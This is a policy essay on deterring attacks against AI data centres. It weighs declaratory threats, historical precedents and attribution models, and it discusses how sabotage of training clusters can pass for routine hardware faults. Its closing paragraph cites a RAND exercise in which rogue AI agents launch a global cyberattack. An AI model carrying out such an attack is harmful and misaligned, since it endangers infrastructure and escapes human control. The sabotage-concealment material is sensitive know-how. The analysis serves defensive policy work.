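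Sceptics can reply that rivals don't take silence for permission. In the debate that Sagan describes, opponents of explicit nuclear threats argued that the weapons deter without them, because nobody can be sure that devastating retaliation won't come. Similarly, a state thinking of firing missiles at a campus in Texas presumably expects a violent response already and would learn little from a declaration. This reply is convincing for open attacks on American soil, but much less so for theft, cyber sabotage and strikes on company property abroad, where a rival might wonder whether Washington would treat the loss as a private company's problem.

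The other argument for declaring a policy before an attack is that the United States may end up retaliating even without one. Gekker and colleagues warn that it would then bear the risks of escalation without having prevented the attack. Suppose the true chance of retaliation is 0.5, but the rival believes it is 0.3 and so attacks. If the United States identifies the attacker, half the time both sides suffer a retaliation that neither wanted. This is the best case for declaring, because a declaration would only need to correct the rival's estimate, not make the government more willing to retaliate.

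Even without a declared policy, retaliating for a first attack may deter a second. Declarations can also come too late. Sagan cites President Kennedy's September 1962 warnings against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, which came well after the Kremlin had decided to send them. That risk is a reason to declare a policy early, before a rival has invested in a plan, rather than stay silent.

### Advertising value and weakness

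Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could encourage attacks, because a government that publicly designates AI assets as strategic may show its enemies that those assets are valuable and vulnerable.

In the rule, this would raise V, the value of the damage to the attacker, or p, the chance of success. In the example, with r at 0.5, the declaration would no longer deter an attack once V rose from 100 to about 119, or once p rose from 0.8 to 0.95. Either increase is conceivable, so a declaration that drew attention to an overlooked weakness could do more harm than good.

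A declaration would reveal little about the largest sites, though. Iran chose its targets without help from any American declaration, and companies already announce the size and location of new campuses. Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that three counties of Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon, contain more than 300 data centres, which foreign intelligence services must already know about. The objection is stronger for information that rivals don't have, such as which building holds a particular model's weights or which commercial site runs military work. Drafters can avoid revealing such details by describing a category of asset instead of publishing a list.

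A declaration could also help an attacker justify a strike. Balents argues that sharing a site between military and commercial users becomes a liability once the site contributes meaningfully to military activity. Russia defended its strikes on Ukrainian data centres by saying that the centres handled military intelligence. If the United States said it would protect its data centres because its armed forces depend on them, an enemy could cite the declaration as proof that they were military targets. It would be safer to stress that civilians depend on the data centres.

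### What a list leaves out

Naming some assets may suggest that others can be attacked without retaliation. In the classic example, the American Secretary of State gave a speech on 12 January 1950 describing a "defensive perimeter" that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines, but left out South Korea (Acheson, 1950, *Speech on the Far East*). North Korea invaded the South less than six months later, and Acheson's critics said he had given it a green light.

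Acheson had still offered the countries beyond the line some prospect of help. He said that nobody could guarantee them against attack, but that if one came, the people attacked would have to resist first and then rely on "the entire civilized world" under the United Nations Charter. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the omission drew little comment at first, but *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) describes shock and panic in South Korea.

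Matray concludes that the speech probably had little to do with the invasion. Soviet documents show that Stalin withheld his approval until April 1950, mainly because he feared American intervention, and that he kept worrying about it until the war began. Other historians disagree. Matray cites a book that relies on an interview with a former Soviet party official, who said the speech significantly affected Stalin's thinking. Another claim is that the North Koreans believed South Korea was inside the perimeter because of a false newspaper report. Documents from the time are probably better evidence than an official's memory decades later, so the case is a weak basis for claiming that omissions invite attack.

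Acheson argued in his defence that the Russians, if they were looking for signs of American intentions, would have paid more attention to the campaign to withdraw American troops from Korea and to Congress's defeat of a small aid bill. This is plausible, but if rivals pay more attention to troops and money than to speeches, then a careful declaration does less good, just as a careless omission does less harm.

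American politicians made the same objection to Biden's list in 2021. "What's not on the list?" asked Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, according to The Washington Times (2021). Republicans wanted Biden to put the whole country off limits. That would have left no gaps, but no government could keep a promise to punish every intrusion. The specific draft above has a similar gap, since a rival could choose to attack a data centre that draws 90 megawatts. A sentence reserving the right to respond to attacks on anything else would narrow the gap, though Acheson's speech contained something similar and his critics ignored it.

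### The commitment trap

A government may also regret its declaration when the time comes to act on it. Sagan called this the "commitment trap" when writing about the American policy of "calculated ambiguity", under which officials hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. He argued that such a threat works, if at all, because the president would feel compelled to carry it out to protect his own reputation and the country's. But any threat can fail, and if this one did, the same pressure would push the president towards a nuclear strike that he would otherwise have rejected.

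Sagan's main evidence is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, Kennedy warned in fairly vague terms that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and that the United States "would act". When the missiles were discovered, he still felt bound by these words. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. Sagan adds that Kennedy's October promise of full retaliation for any missile launched from Cuba would have increased the pressure for all-out nuclear war if one had been launched by accident.

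This counts against Harding's hope that ambiguity will leave the government free to choose its response. Sagan thinks a threat that leaves the government entirely free gives a rival no extra reason to believe it. Officials are also bad at staying vague. In March 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces misstated the policy to reporters, saying nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, and newspapers reported this as the policy. Any declaration about AI infrastructure would have to work despite years of similar paraphrasing by presidents, generals and press officers.

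The two-document design has a related problem. Before the 1991 war, Bush and his advisers privately ruled out using nuclear weapons but let Iraq wonder whether they would. Several of them later disclosed this in their memoirs. Sagan worried that future leaders would have to make blunter threats as a result, since an ambiguous one would look like another bluff. A leak would do the same damage if the classified policy on AI infrastructure turned out to be much milder than the public statement suggested, so the two documents should agree in substance even if they differ in detail.

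These objections don't apply to every declaration. Sagan wanted to replace the nuclear hints with a firmer promise of "prompt and devastating" conventional retaliation. He objected to threatening something that the government would not want to do. Having to impose sanctions for stealing weights against its better judgment would do a government far less harm than having to start a nuclear war. The trap is therefore a more serious problem for Harding's "decisive force" than for the milder measures in the RAND and Irregular agenda.

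Martin and Sagan (2001), in *Correspondence*, argued over whether calculated ambiguity was a mistake. Sagan asked whether the improvement in deterrence was worth the greater chance of a nuclear response if deterrence failed. The same comparison is possible for data centres. Suppose a declaration raises the real chance of retaliation after an attack from 0.3 to 0.5, and the government is equally good at identifying attackers either way. It will then retaliate less often than before only if the declaration cuts the chance of an attack by more than 40 per cent, for example from 10 per cent a year to below 6. A smaller cut could still be worthwhile, because it would mean fewer wrecked data centres, but the government would have to accept more frequent retaliation.

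## What governments have declared about infrastructure, and whether it held

No government appears to have said publicly how it would punish a state that attacked its AI infrastructure. Several have called data centres critical and promised to help protect them, but this doesn't commit those governments to do anything after an attack. Governments have issued firmer warnings about other infrastructure, such as satellites and gas plants, and attackers have tested some of those warnings.

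### What Washington has said about data centres

In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the United States came closest to threatening retaliation for attacks on data centres. The White House released it on 6 March, five days after Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Emirates. The administration lists data centres among the infrastructure it will "identify, prioritize, and harden". Elsewhere it promises to "impose consequences" on those who act against the United States and says it will not confine its responses to cyberspace. A foreign official could conclude from these passages together that hacking an American data centre might bring sanctions or even an air strike, but the administration doesn't connect them. It gives no threshold of harm, and its warning covers everyone from foreign intelligence services to online scammers. The strategy is about attacks through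 computer networks, so it has little bearing on drones.

As proof of its resolve, the administration cites the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers, the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. These show that it is willing to use force, but only the seizure was a response to something done through computers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the last four administrations responded to cyberattacks with sanctions and indictments. A rival would probably give that record more weight than the new language. Trump's first administration had already made a similar promise in the White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), which said it would "deter and, if necessary, punish" malicious use of cyber tools.

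In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required defence and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include sharing intelligence, vetting staff and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres. The memorandum contains no public threat against attackers.

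The new memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's AI memorandum of October 2024. Gekker and colleagues, writing in July, still cited the Biden memorandum as evidence that protecting American AI from foreign spies was official policy and a "top-tier intelligence priority". That is probably still the government's aim. A classified annex to the new memorandum was due within 90 days. If officials used it to set out responses to attacks, they have written something like the internal part of the design that Gekker and colleagues recommend. That design also has a public part, and without it the annex can deter only a rival that has learned its contents.

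The clearest statement of a theory of deterrence is in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026). It adopts deterrence by denial, under which critical functions should be spread across different places, reserves and technologies so that no single attack disables them all. The administration also complains that adversaries look for ways to pursue their aims "below our threshold for military response". It does not say where the threshold is, perhaps because that would show adversaries how far they could go.

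Earlier documents add little beyond ways to notice an attack and cope with it. The Record's *On cyber, Trump's national security strategy emphasizes industry and regional partners* (2025) reports that in its 2025 National Security Strategy the administration wanted to work with American companies to monitor threats to critical networks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and agencies would share information about threats to AI.

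Members of Congress have also concentrated on protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), a bill introduced in May by Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, would give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 180 days to identify which data centres should count as critical infrastructure. CISA would also have to send Congress a strategy for defending them that accounts for their substations and power lines. The bill's other purpose is to protect people who live near data centres. Subramanyam says in his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026) that some of his constituents live within 100 feet of one. A Senate bill described in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Critical Infrastructure from Drones* (2026) would let federally trained guards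 act against drones over critical sites. Neither bill would commit the country to retaliate.

### What designation does

Calling something critical infrastructure mostly changes the relationship between a government and the companies that run it. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive may require data centre operators to manage cyber risks and report incidents, according to Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks*. China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure also require operators to assess their security and report serious incidents.

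Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, before setting most of the duties that would go with that status. The designation put them in the same class as energy and water and entitled them to more government help in an emergency, but it didn't commit Britain to respond to an attacker in any particular way. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (April 2026) still described Britain as weighing new cybersecurity rules for them.

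The US government counts data centres as part of information technology, a critical sector, but this has brought them few obligations. Bloomberg Government reports that the administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements for data centres, and that owners largely set their own. CISA had been trying to work out how a data centre's failure would affect sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown stopped the work, and apparently no one has decided which data centres matter most.

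Russia has begun to sort its data centres by importance while under attack. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* describes recommendations that the digital ministry approved in October. The top category covers sites where damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and new ones should be built underground or in bunkers. Other categories cover data centres that matter to a region or an industry, and those that matter mainly to their owner. An hour is a low threshold, so the top category could be large. Although Russia has made threats during the war, these recommendations deal with concealment, protection and coordination with emergency services.

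Designation as critical infrastructure can still help deter attacks. If operators have to keep backups, an attacker gains less from wrecking a site, and if they have to report intrusions, the government may identify the culprit sooner. But designation gives a foreign government no new reason to expect retaliation.

### Biden's list of 16 sectors

In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of the 16 sectors that the United States classes as critical infrastructure, and warned that he would respond in cyberspace if Russia broke the rules. The list on its face covered data centres, since information technology is one of the 16 sectors.

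Attacks by criminals continued. Within three weeks a Russian-speaking ransomware group, REvil, attacked the American software company Kaseya and through it hundreds of businesses. In September another group, BlackMatter, hit a grain cooperative in Iowa, although food and agriculture was on the list. Neither attack is known to have come from the Russian state, so whether Putin broke the understanding depends on whether it obliged him to restrain criminals, as Biden thought it did.

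There were also signs of restraint. REvil's websites disappeared in July 2021, and in January 2022 Russia arrested several people it accused of belonging to the group, saying it had acted at America's request. Biden's warning may have prompted both events, but there are other possible explanations. The group may have gone into hiding because it had attracted too much attention, and American and allied agencies were working against it directly. By January Russia was massing troops around Ukraine, so the arrests may have been meant to win goodwill before an invasion. Cooperation ended when the invasion began, so it is unclear whether it would otherwise have lasted.

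The Russian state doesn't seem to have disabled a listed sector on American soil since then, even while the United States was arming Ukraine. There were smaller incidents, such as one in January 2024, when a pro-Russian hacking group made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. The United States later imposed sanctions on two of the group's members. One would expect this pattern if Russia feared a serious response. But Russia could have feared that response without a list, since large-scale sabotage would have risked direct conflict with a nuclear power.

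### Satellites, nuclear threats and NATO

The American warning about satellites is closer to what AI companies face, because private companies own much of the equipment. The first Trump administration said in its 2017 National Security Strategy that harmful interference with critical parts of America's space systems would meet "a deliberate response at a time, place, manner, and domain of our choosing". In February 2022, as it was invading Ukraine, Russia hacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines.

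The United States publicly blamed Russia in May but does not appear to have announced a separate penalty. It had already imposed heavy sanctions for the invasion, which left fewer penalties to add. It could also say that a commercial network serving European customers was not a critical part of its own space systems. Russia may have expected that, or it may have cared more about cutting Ukrainian communications than about the American reaction. No country is known to have physically destroyed an American satellite, but little of that can be attributed to the warning, because debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites and the strike could start a war.

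The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. Nobody has since attacked American infrastructure on anything like that scale. But the threat is unlikely to have changed anyone's plans, because an attack that severe would probably have brought a devastating conventional response anyway. A nuclear threat is hard to believe for lesser attacks, such as one that shuts down a single data centre for a month.

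In 2014 NATO declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the clause of its treaty that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. It set no threshold, and the allies must agree "on a case-by-case basis" that an attack qualifies. Three years later NotPetya, destructive Russian software aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies in several NATO countries and did billions of dollars of damage. In 2022 Iranian hackers shut down Albanian government services. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the United States imposed sanctions. The allies did not invoke Article 5 after either attack.

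The allies' restraint doesn't prove that the policy was a bluff. The attackers behind NotPetya may not have intended all the damage it did outside Ukraine, and Albania's allies could reasonably think that war would be a disproportionate response to an outage. The policy may also have discouraged something worse. But a hostile state could conclude from the two cases that disruption costing billions might still not draw a military response, which would make the policy a weaker deterrent to attacks on data centres.

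### Volt Typhoon and the problem of preparation

Warnings against causing damage do little to deter intruders who haven't yet caused any. CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI assessed that Chinese state hackers were establishing themselves inside American infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt that infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, according to Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*. The agencies said in early 2024 that the hackers, a group Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had kept their access to some victims for at least five years. Their targets included energy and water companies, on which data centres depend.

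The timing suggests that declared policy did not deter the intrusions. They were under way soon after the American government had threatened to punish malicious cyber activity and had mentioned infrastructure in its nuclear doctrine. They continued after Biden's list, although that was addressed to Russia. The FBI removed the group's malicious software from hundreds of hijacked routers in the winter of 2023–24, but this did not end the problem. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), published in November, repeats the agencies' warning that state-sponsored hackers are preparing for future attacks from inside critical networks.

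The warnings failed to stop China from preparing. They may have helped to stop it from using its access, but the lack of known sabotage has several other possible explanations. China may be saving the access for a war over Taiwan, since using it early would reveal it and let the Americans close it off. Some of the intrusions may be for spying. China may also want the United States to know about the intrusions as a deterrent of its own, because the prospect of blackouts at home could make an American president hesitate to help Taiwan.

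Under the attacker's rule, secret access is worth obtaining because it takes little effort and keeps open the option of a much more valuable attack later. A threat to respond to "significant" attacks doesn't affect that calculation until the attacker decides whether to use the access. The United States could declare that preparation is also forbidden, but it would have trouble saying where spying ends and preparation for sabotage begins. It has also reportedly put similar software into Russia's power grid, which makes the practice awkward for it to condemn.

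### Qatar's critical infrastructure

An American promise to Qatar is the closest thing to the declaration that some people want for AI infrastructure. President Trump made it in an order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, which he signed on 29 September 2025, soon after an Israeli strike on Doha. Under the order, the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security, and will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The Secretary of War must also keep joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response.

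Qatar welcomed the order, and CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls such an explicit guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country. But the next president could easily reverse it, as CSIS points out, and by its own terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. It also commits Washington to less than it first appears to, because a diplomatic protest could count as an appropriate measure.

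Iran tested the declaration within six months. Qatar, one of the world's largest producers of liquefied natural gas (LNG), suspended LNG production on 2 March 2026 after Iranian strikes on energy facilities in the Gulf. On 18 March Israel bombed Iran's part of South Pars, a vast undersea gas field that Iran shares with Qatar. Iran responded the same day by striking Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex and clearly part of its "critical infrastructure". NPR's *Israel and Iran attack gas facilities in a major escalation* (2026) reports extensive damage to a plant there that turns gas into liquid fuels, and a second missile attack early the next day that set several LNG facilities on fire.

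After Iran attacked Ras Laffan, Qatar expelled Iran's military attachés. Trump called the attack unjustifiable and threatened to "massively blow up the entirety" of South Pars if Iran attacked Qatar's LNG again (Fouda, 2026, *Trump threatens to 'entirely blow up' Iran's largest gas field*). He did not announce a strike in return for the damage already done. The United States was bombing Iran every day by then, so it could claim to be taking military measures, but the bombing had begun before the attack on Ras Laffan.

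The order didn't prevent the attack, and Iran treated Qatar much as it treated neighbours that had no such order, targeting gas and oil facilities in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in the same round of strikes. But, as with the strikes on data centres, the war was already under way, so this is a poor test of what the order would have done in peacetime. Iran may also have valued the damage unusually highly, because the oil price had risen by more than half since the war began and every further rise increased the pressure on Washington to stop. Ras Laffan was also an obvious choice for revenge, because it was the Qatari counterpart of the site Israel had just bombed.

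Trump's threat to destroy South Pars was better designed than the order in some respects. It named the forbidden act and the penalty, and it came with an assurance that Israel would not attack South Pars again, which gave Iran something to gain by holding back. But the assurance depended on Trump's influence over Israel. He said the United States had known nothing of the Israeli strike, while the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that he had known of it in advance and supported it, according to Chronicle.lu's *Trump Says Israel Attacked Iran Gas Field Without US, Qatari Involvement*. If Iranian leaders believed those reports, they had little reason to trust his promise.

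Qatar is also very unlikely to have wanted the penalty, which was for the United States to destroy the whole of the field that Qatar shares with Iran. It had condemned Israel's limited strike on the Iranian side as "dangerous and irresponsible". An ally may not welcome retaliation on its behalf, especially when it is next to the target.

It is also hard to say whether the threat worked. The second wave of missiles came early Thursday morning in Qatar, which was Wednesday evening in Washington. Trump posted late on Wednesday, so the missiles may have come before his warning. If Iran held back after that, it could also be because Israel left South Pars alone, or because Ras Laffan was a less valuable target once production had stopped and much of the site had burned.

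### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan made a different kind of promise, which has a much better record. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Neither side threatens a penalty, but each has facilities of its own at stake. The agreement came into force in January 1991, and every 1 January since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites it covers.

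In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. India struck Pakistani air bases, one of them close to the Kirana Hills, where many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit the storage site. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no release of radiation from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The two countries' agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations therefore seems to have held. They exchanged lists of those installations on 1 January 2026, for the 35th consecutive time according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

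The lists may deserve some of the credit. They make it harder for an attacker to claim that it hit a reactor by mistake, and the yearly exchange keeps the two governments in some contact when relations are bad. However, NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each government has questioned whether the other's list is complete. The agreement has survived these doubts, which suggests that an incomplete list can still be useful.

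But both countries had strong reasons to avoid hitting reactors even without the agreement. Radioactive material could drift over the attacker's own territory or troops, and hitting a site connected with nuclear weapons might bring a nuclear response. The fighting was also short, and neither side needed to destroy a reactor to achieve its aims. The two countries have never fought a comparable war without the agreement, so nobody can say how much difference it made.

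Data centres lack most of these natural protections. A burning server hall doesn't contaminate the attacker's farmland, and attackers in Ukraine and Russia had many military and economic reasons to start the fire. India proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic sites, the closest the two governments came to covering such targets, but Pakistan repeatedly rejected the idea. NTI thinks the prospects worsened when India drafted a nuclear doctrine that relied on threatening unacceptable damage, because a country that deters its rival by threatening its cities and economy can't easily promise not to attack them. A no-attack pledge between AI powers would face the same difficulty if either wanted to deter the other by threatening its data centres.

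## Identifying the attacker

In the attacker's rule, the chance of being identified is a single number, a, but a justified response depends on several steps. Someone has to notice the damage, recognise it as an attack rather than a breakdown, and work out who did it. A government that wants allies and voters to accept its response also has to prove its case in public.

A drone strike usually passes all of these tests within days. Staff can't miss the explosion, the wreckage rules out an accident, and the type of drone helps identify the sender, especially in a war with few participants. Amazon confirmed the attacks of 1 March, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats Iran's responsibility as settled. The intended target may still be unclear when the sender is known. Help Net Security attributes the damage in Bahrain to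 debris from a downed drone, which would explain why accounts of Iran's aim there differ. A small, unmarked drone launched from near the site in peacetime would be harder to trace than an Iranian Shahed.

### Sabotage that looks like a breakdown

Covert sabotage may never prompt a search for suspects, because large training clusters break down so often that it could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Training a model takes thousands of AI chips (GPUs) that usually have to work in step, so one failed chip can stop the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware-related faults caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure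 every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one roughly every 30 minutes.

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 used 16,384 GPUs and was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The largest clusters are now several times larger.

If a saboteur caused one extra failure a day in a 100,000-GPU cluster that already has 80, nobody could detect it from the count alone, but it would also do little harm. An attacker that wants to delay a project by months has to cause much more disruption, which gives engineers more to find.

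Engineers are also mainly trying to restart training, not find a culprit. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, and only 1 per cent of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job had an unknown cause. Yet a label such as "memory fault" identifies what broke, not necessarily why. Engineers sometimes have little reason to look further. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

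Parts can also keep working but slow down, which engineers call a gray failure. Gray failures caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026), so even a long slowdown is fairly normal.

The hardest faults to explain are silent data corruptions, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to silent data corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced them all to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters had suddenly jumped in value. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an older estimate from Google of one silent corruption event every week or two while it was training Gemini. There is no sign that sabotage caused any of these faults, but an investigator would have to rule out many innocent explanations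 before alleging it.

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site malfunction for more than a year. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European researchers found the software only after it had infected computers worldwide. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies partly on effective sabotage techniques. The same ambiguity is therefore a problem for MAIM, because a rival that mistakes sabotage for bad luck receives no warning.

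### Naming the actor and proving it

Investigators who recognise an attack can still blame the wrong party. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from American military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, officials suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team there. Baliga and colleagues report that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Some attackers try to cause such mistakes. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea.

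Gekker and colleagues write that the US government generally traces major cyber operations to their source and often identifies the specific group. They say it has more trouble producing proof that the public will find credible, so the accused state can plausibly deny responsibility. This is probably right about operations that officials know of, but it doesn't cover sabotage that was mistaken for a breakdown.

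Public proof is harder partly because the best evidence may come from intercepted messages or from access to the attacker's own computers. Publishing it would show the attacker which weakness to fix. Public attribution also takes time. The United States publicly blamed Russia for the Viasat hack about three months after it happened. A government can impose some penalties without convincing everyone, but it would struggle to justify an air strike with evidence it refuses to show. Gekker and colleagues therefore want any deterrence strategy to settle how the United States will act when the accused state disputes its findings. If the strategy can't settle that, a rival may expect agencies to identify it but not expect retaliation, which lowers r as well as a.

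Suppose a declaration has raised r to 0.5 in the invented example. With a at 0.9, the attacker expects to lose 95 and gain 80, so it does not attack. If it can do the same damage covertly and a falls to 0.3, its expected loss is only 5 + (0.3 × 0.5 × 200) = 35, and attacking is worthwhile again. Even certain retaliation against an identified attacker would raise the expected loss only to 65, which is still less than the gain.

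Even with competent investigators, a could be only 0.3. This would happen if the victim noticed 90 per cent of attacks, recognised half of those as attacks, and named the right actor in two-thirds of the cases it recognised. Naming the right actor every time would raise a only to 0.45. With r at 0.5, deterrence needs an a of at least 0.75, so even a victim that always named the right actor would have to recognise about five in six of the attacks it noticed.

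### When there are several suspects

The attacker's rule covers a single attacker, but governments usually have several suspects. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model with one defender and any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender can't see whether anyone attacked, or who did. It receives only a noisy signal, which represents all its evidence about what happened. The signal may suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough that a suspect is guilty.

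In simplified notation, the chance that attacker A is guilty, given the evidence, is

k<sub>A</sub>e<sub>A</sub> / (k<sub>A</sub>e<sub>A</sub> + k<sub>B</sub>e<sub>B</sub> + … + f)

Here k<sub>A</sub> is the chance that A attacks and e<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an attack by A would leave this evidence. Each other suspect adds a similar term, and f is the chance that the evidence appears without any attack.

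Suppose A and B each attack with a chance of 0.1, either would leave the same evidence half the time, and f is zero. Each is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If A's chance of attacking rises to 0.3, the probabilities become 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. A government that would have punished B at 50 per cent now leaves it alone, so one attacker's aggression encourages the other to attack. Frequent breakdowns protect both attackers, because if f is 0.3 instead of zero, the same evidence makes A only 30 per cent likely to be guilty and B 10 per cent.

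In an interview with MIT News, Wolitzky applied this to American policy, saying that automatically retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack without punishment. The use of North Korean addresses in the Olympics attack fits the model, but it doesn't prove that Russia would have held back without another likely suspect to imitate.

In the model, unlike in the simple rule, an attacker weighs only how much attacking raises its chance of punishment. If it expects to be blamed for whatever goes wrong, it has less to lose by attacking, so false accusations weaken deterrence much as a lack of assurance does.

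### How better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which better detection makes things worse. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who was responsible. It misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest leave evidence that points mainly to Israel. A second kind of evidence comes only from Saudi attacks, so Iran can retaliate with confidence when it finds that evidence.

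Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against the Saudis, and they attack more often. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran becomes less sure about Israel too. In the end both countries attack whenever they get the chance, and Iran never retaliates.

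Seeking too much certainty can also backfire. In another of their examples, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding it proves North Korea's guilt, but investigators often fail to find it even when North Korea is responsible. Attacks without the snippet now look more like false alarms, so the United States retaliates against them less often, and the chance of an attack rises from one in four to one in three.

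These examples show that better detection can weaken deterrence, not that it usually does. They also assume that attackers know what the defender can detect, and they leave out the operator's most obvious reason for wanting better detection, stopping the damage. They don't justify turning down a tamper sensor. But a sensor that reveals more attacks without any evidence of who carried them out may do little for deterrence.

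Cutting false alarms is safer because, in the model, it never makes any attacker more aggressive. More reliable chips and better fault diagnosis therefore help an AI company deter attacks as well as train models, since each remaining unexplained failure becomes more suspicious. Meta has built a tool to find servers that silently corrupt data. It repeats the same training calculations on the servers and compares the results. Meta designed it for ordinary faults, but it would also help rule out innocent explanations in a sabotage inquiry.

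### Committing to a rule in advance

A government that decides case by case whether to retaliate will worry about punishing the wrong country. Baliga and colleagues find that it does better if it can commit to a rule beforehand, for example through a military doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it. Under the best rule in their model, no attacker becomes more aggressive, and the government retaliates more often after at least some kinds of evidence.

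The best rule calls for more frequent retaliation only after some kinds of evidence. In one example, a government without a rule retaliates half the time whether its evidence is middling or strong. Under the best rule, it retaliates 75 per cent of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. The firmer response deters so many attacks that middling evidence is now more likely to be a false alarm. The policy essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) also recommends retaliating aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and holding back when it isn't.

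A government that followed this advice would promise to respond firmly to well-evidenced attacks on AI infrastructure and promise nothing about unexplained failures. It would not treat the location of the attacking computers as enough to identify the attacker, because attackers can use machines in other countries. It also would not automatically focus on the most aggressive rival. In the model, extra threats are better aimed at attackers whose attacks are easy to trace or who would respond most to a slightly higher risk of retaliation.

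The drawback of publishing a standard of evidence is that saboteurs learn how well they have to hide. Lowering the standard would only bring more mistaken retaliation, so a government probably has to accept that threats will do little against well-hidden sabotage. Signalling the ability to retaliate may be a partial remedy. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that it can sometimes deter an attacker even when the defender's attribution is imperfect. The 2020 model also assumes that a government sure of the culprit would be willing to strike back, but it may not be.

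### Attackers beyond the reach of threats against states

Some attackers have no territory or government to threaten. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants found they needed proper attribution before they could shape an international response. A government that assumed a state was behind such an attack might retaliate against an uninvolved country.

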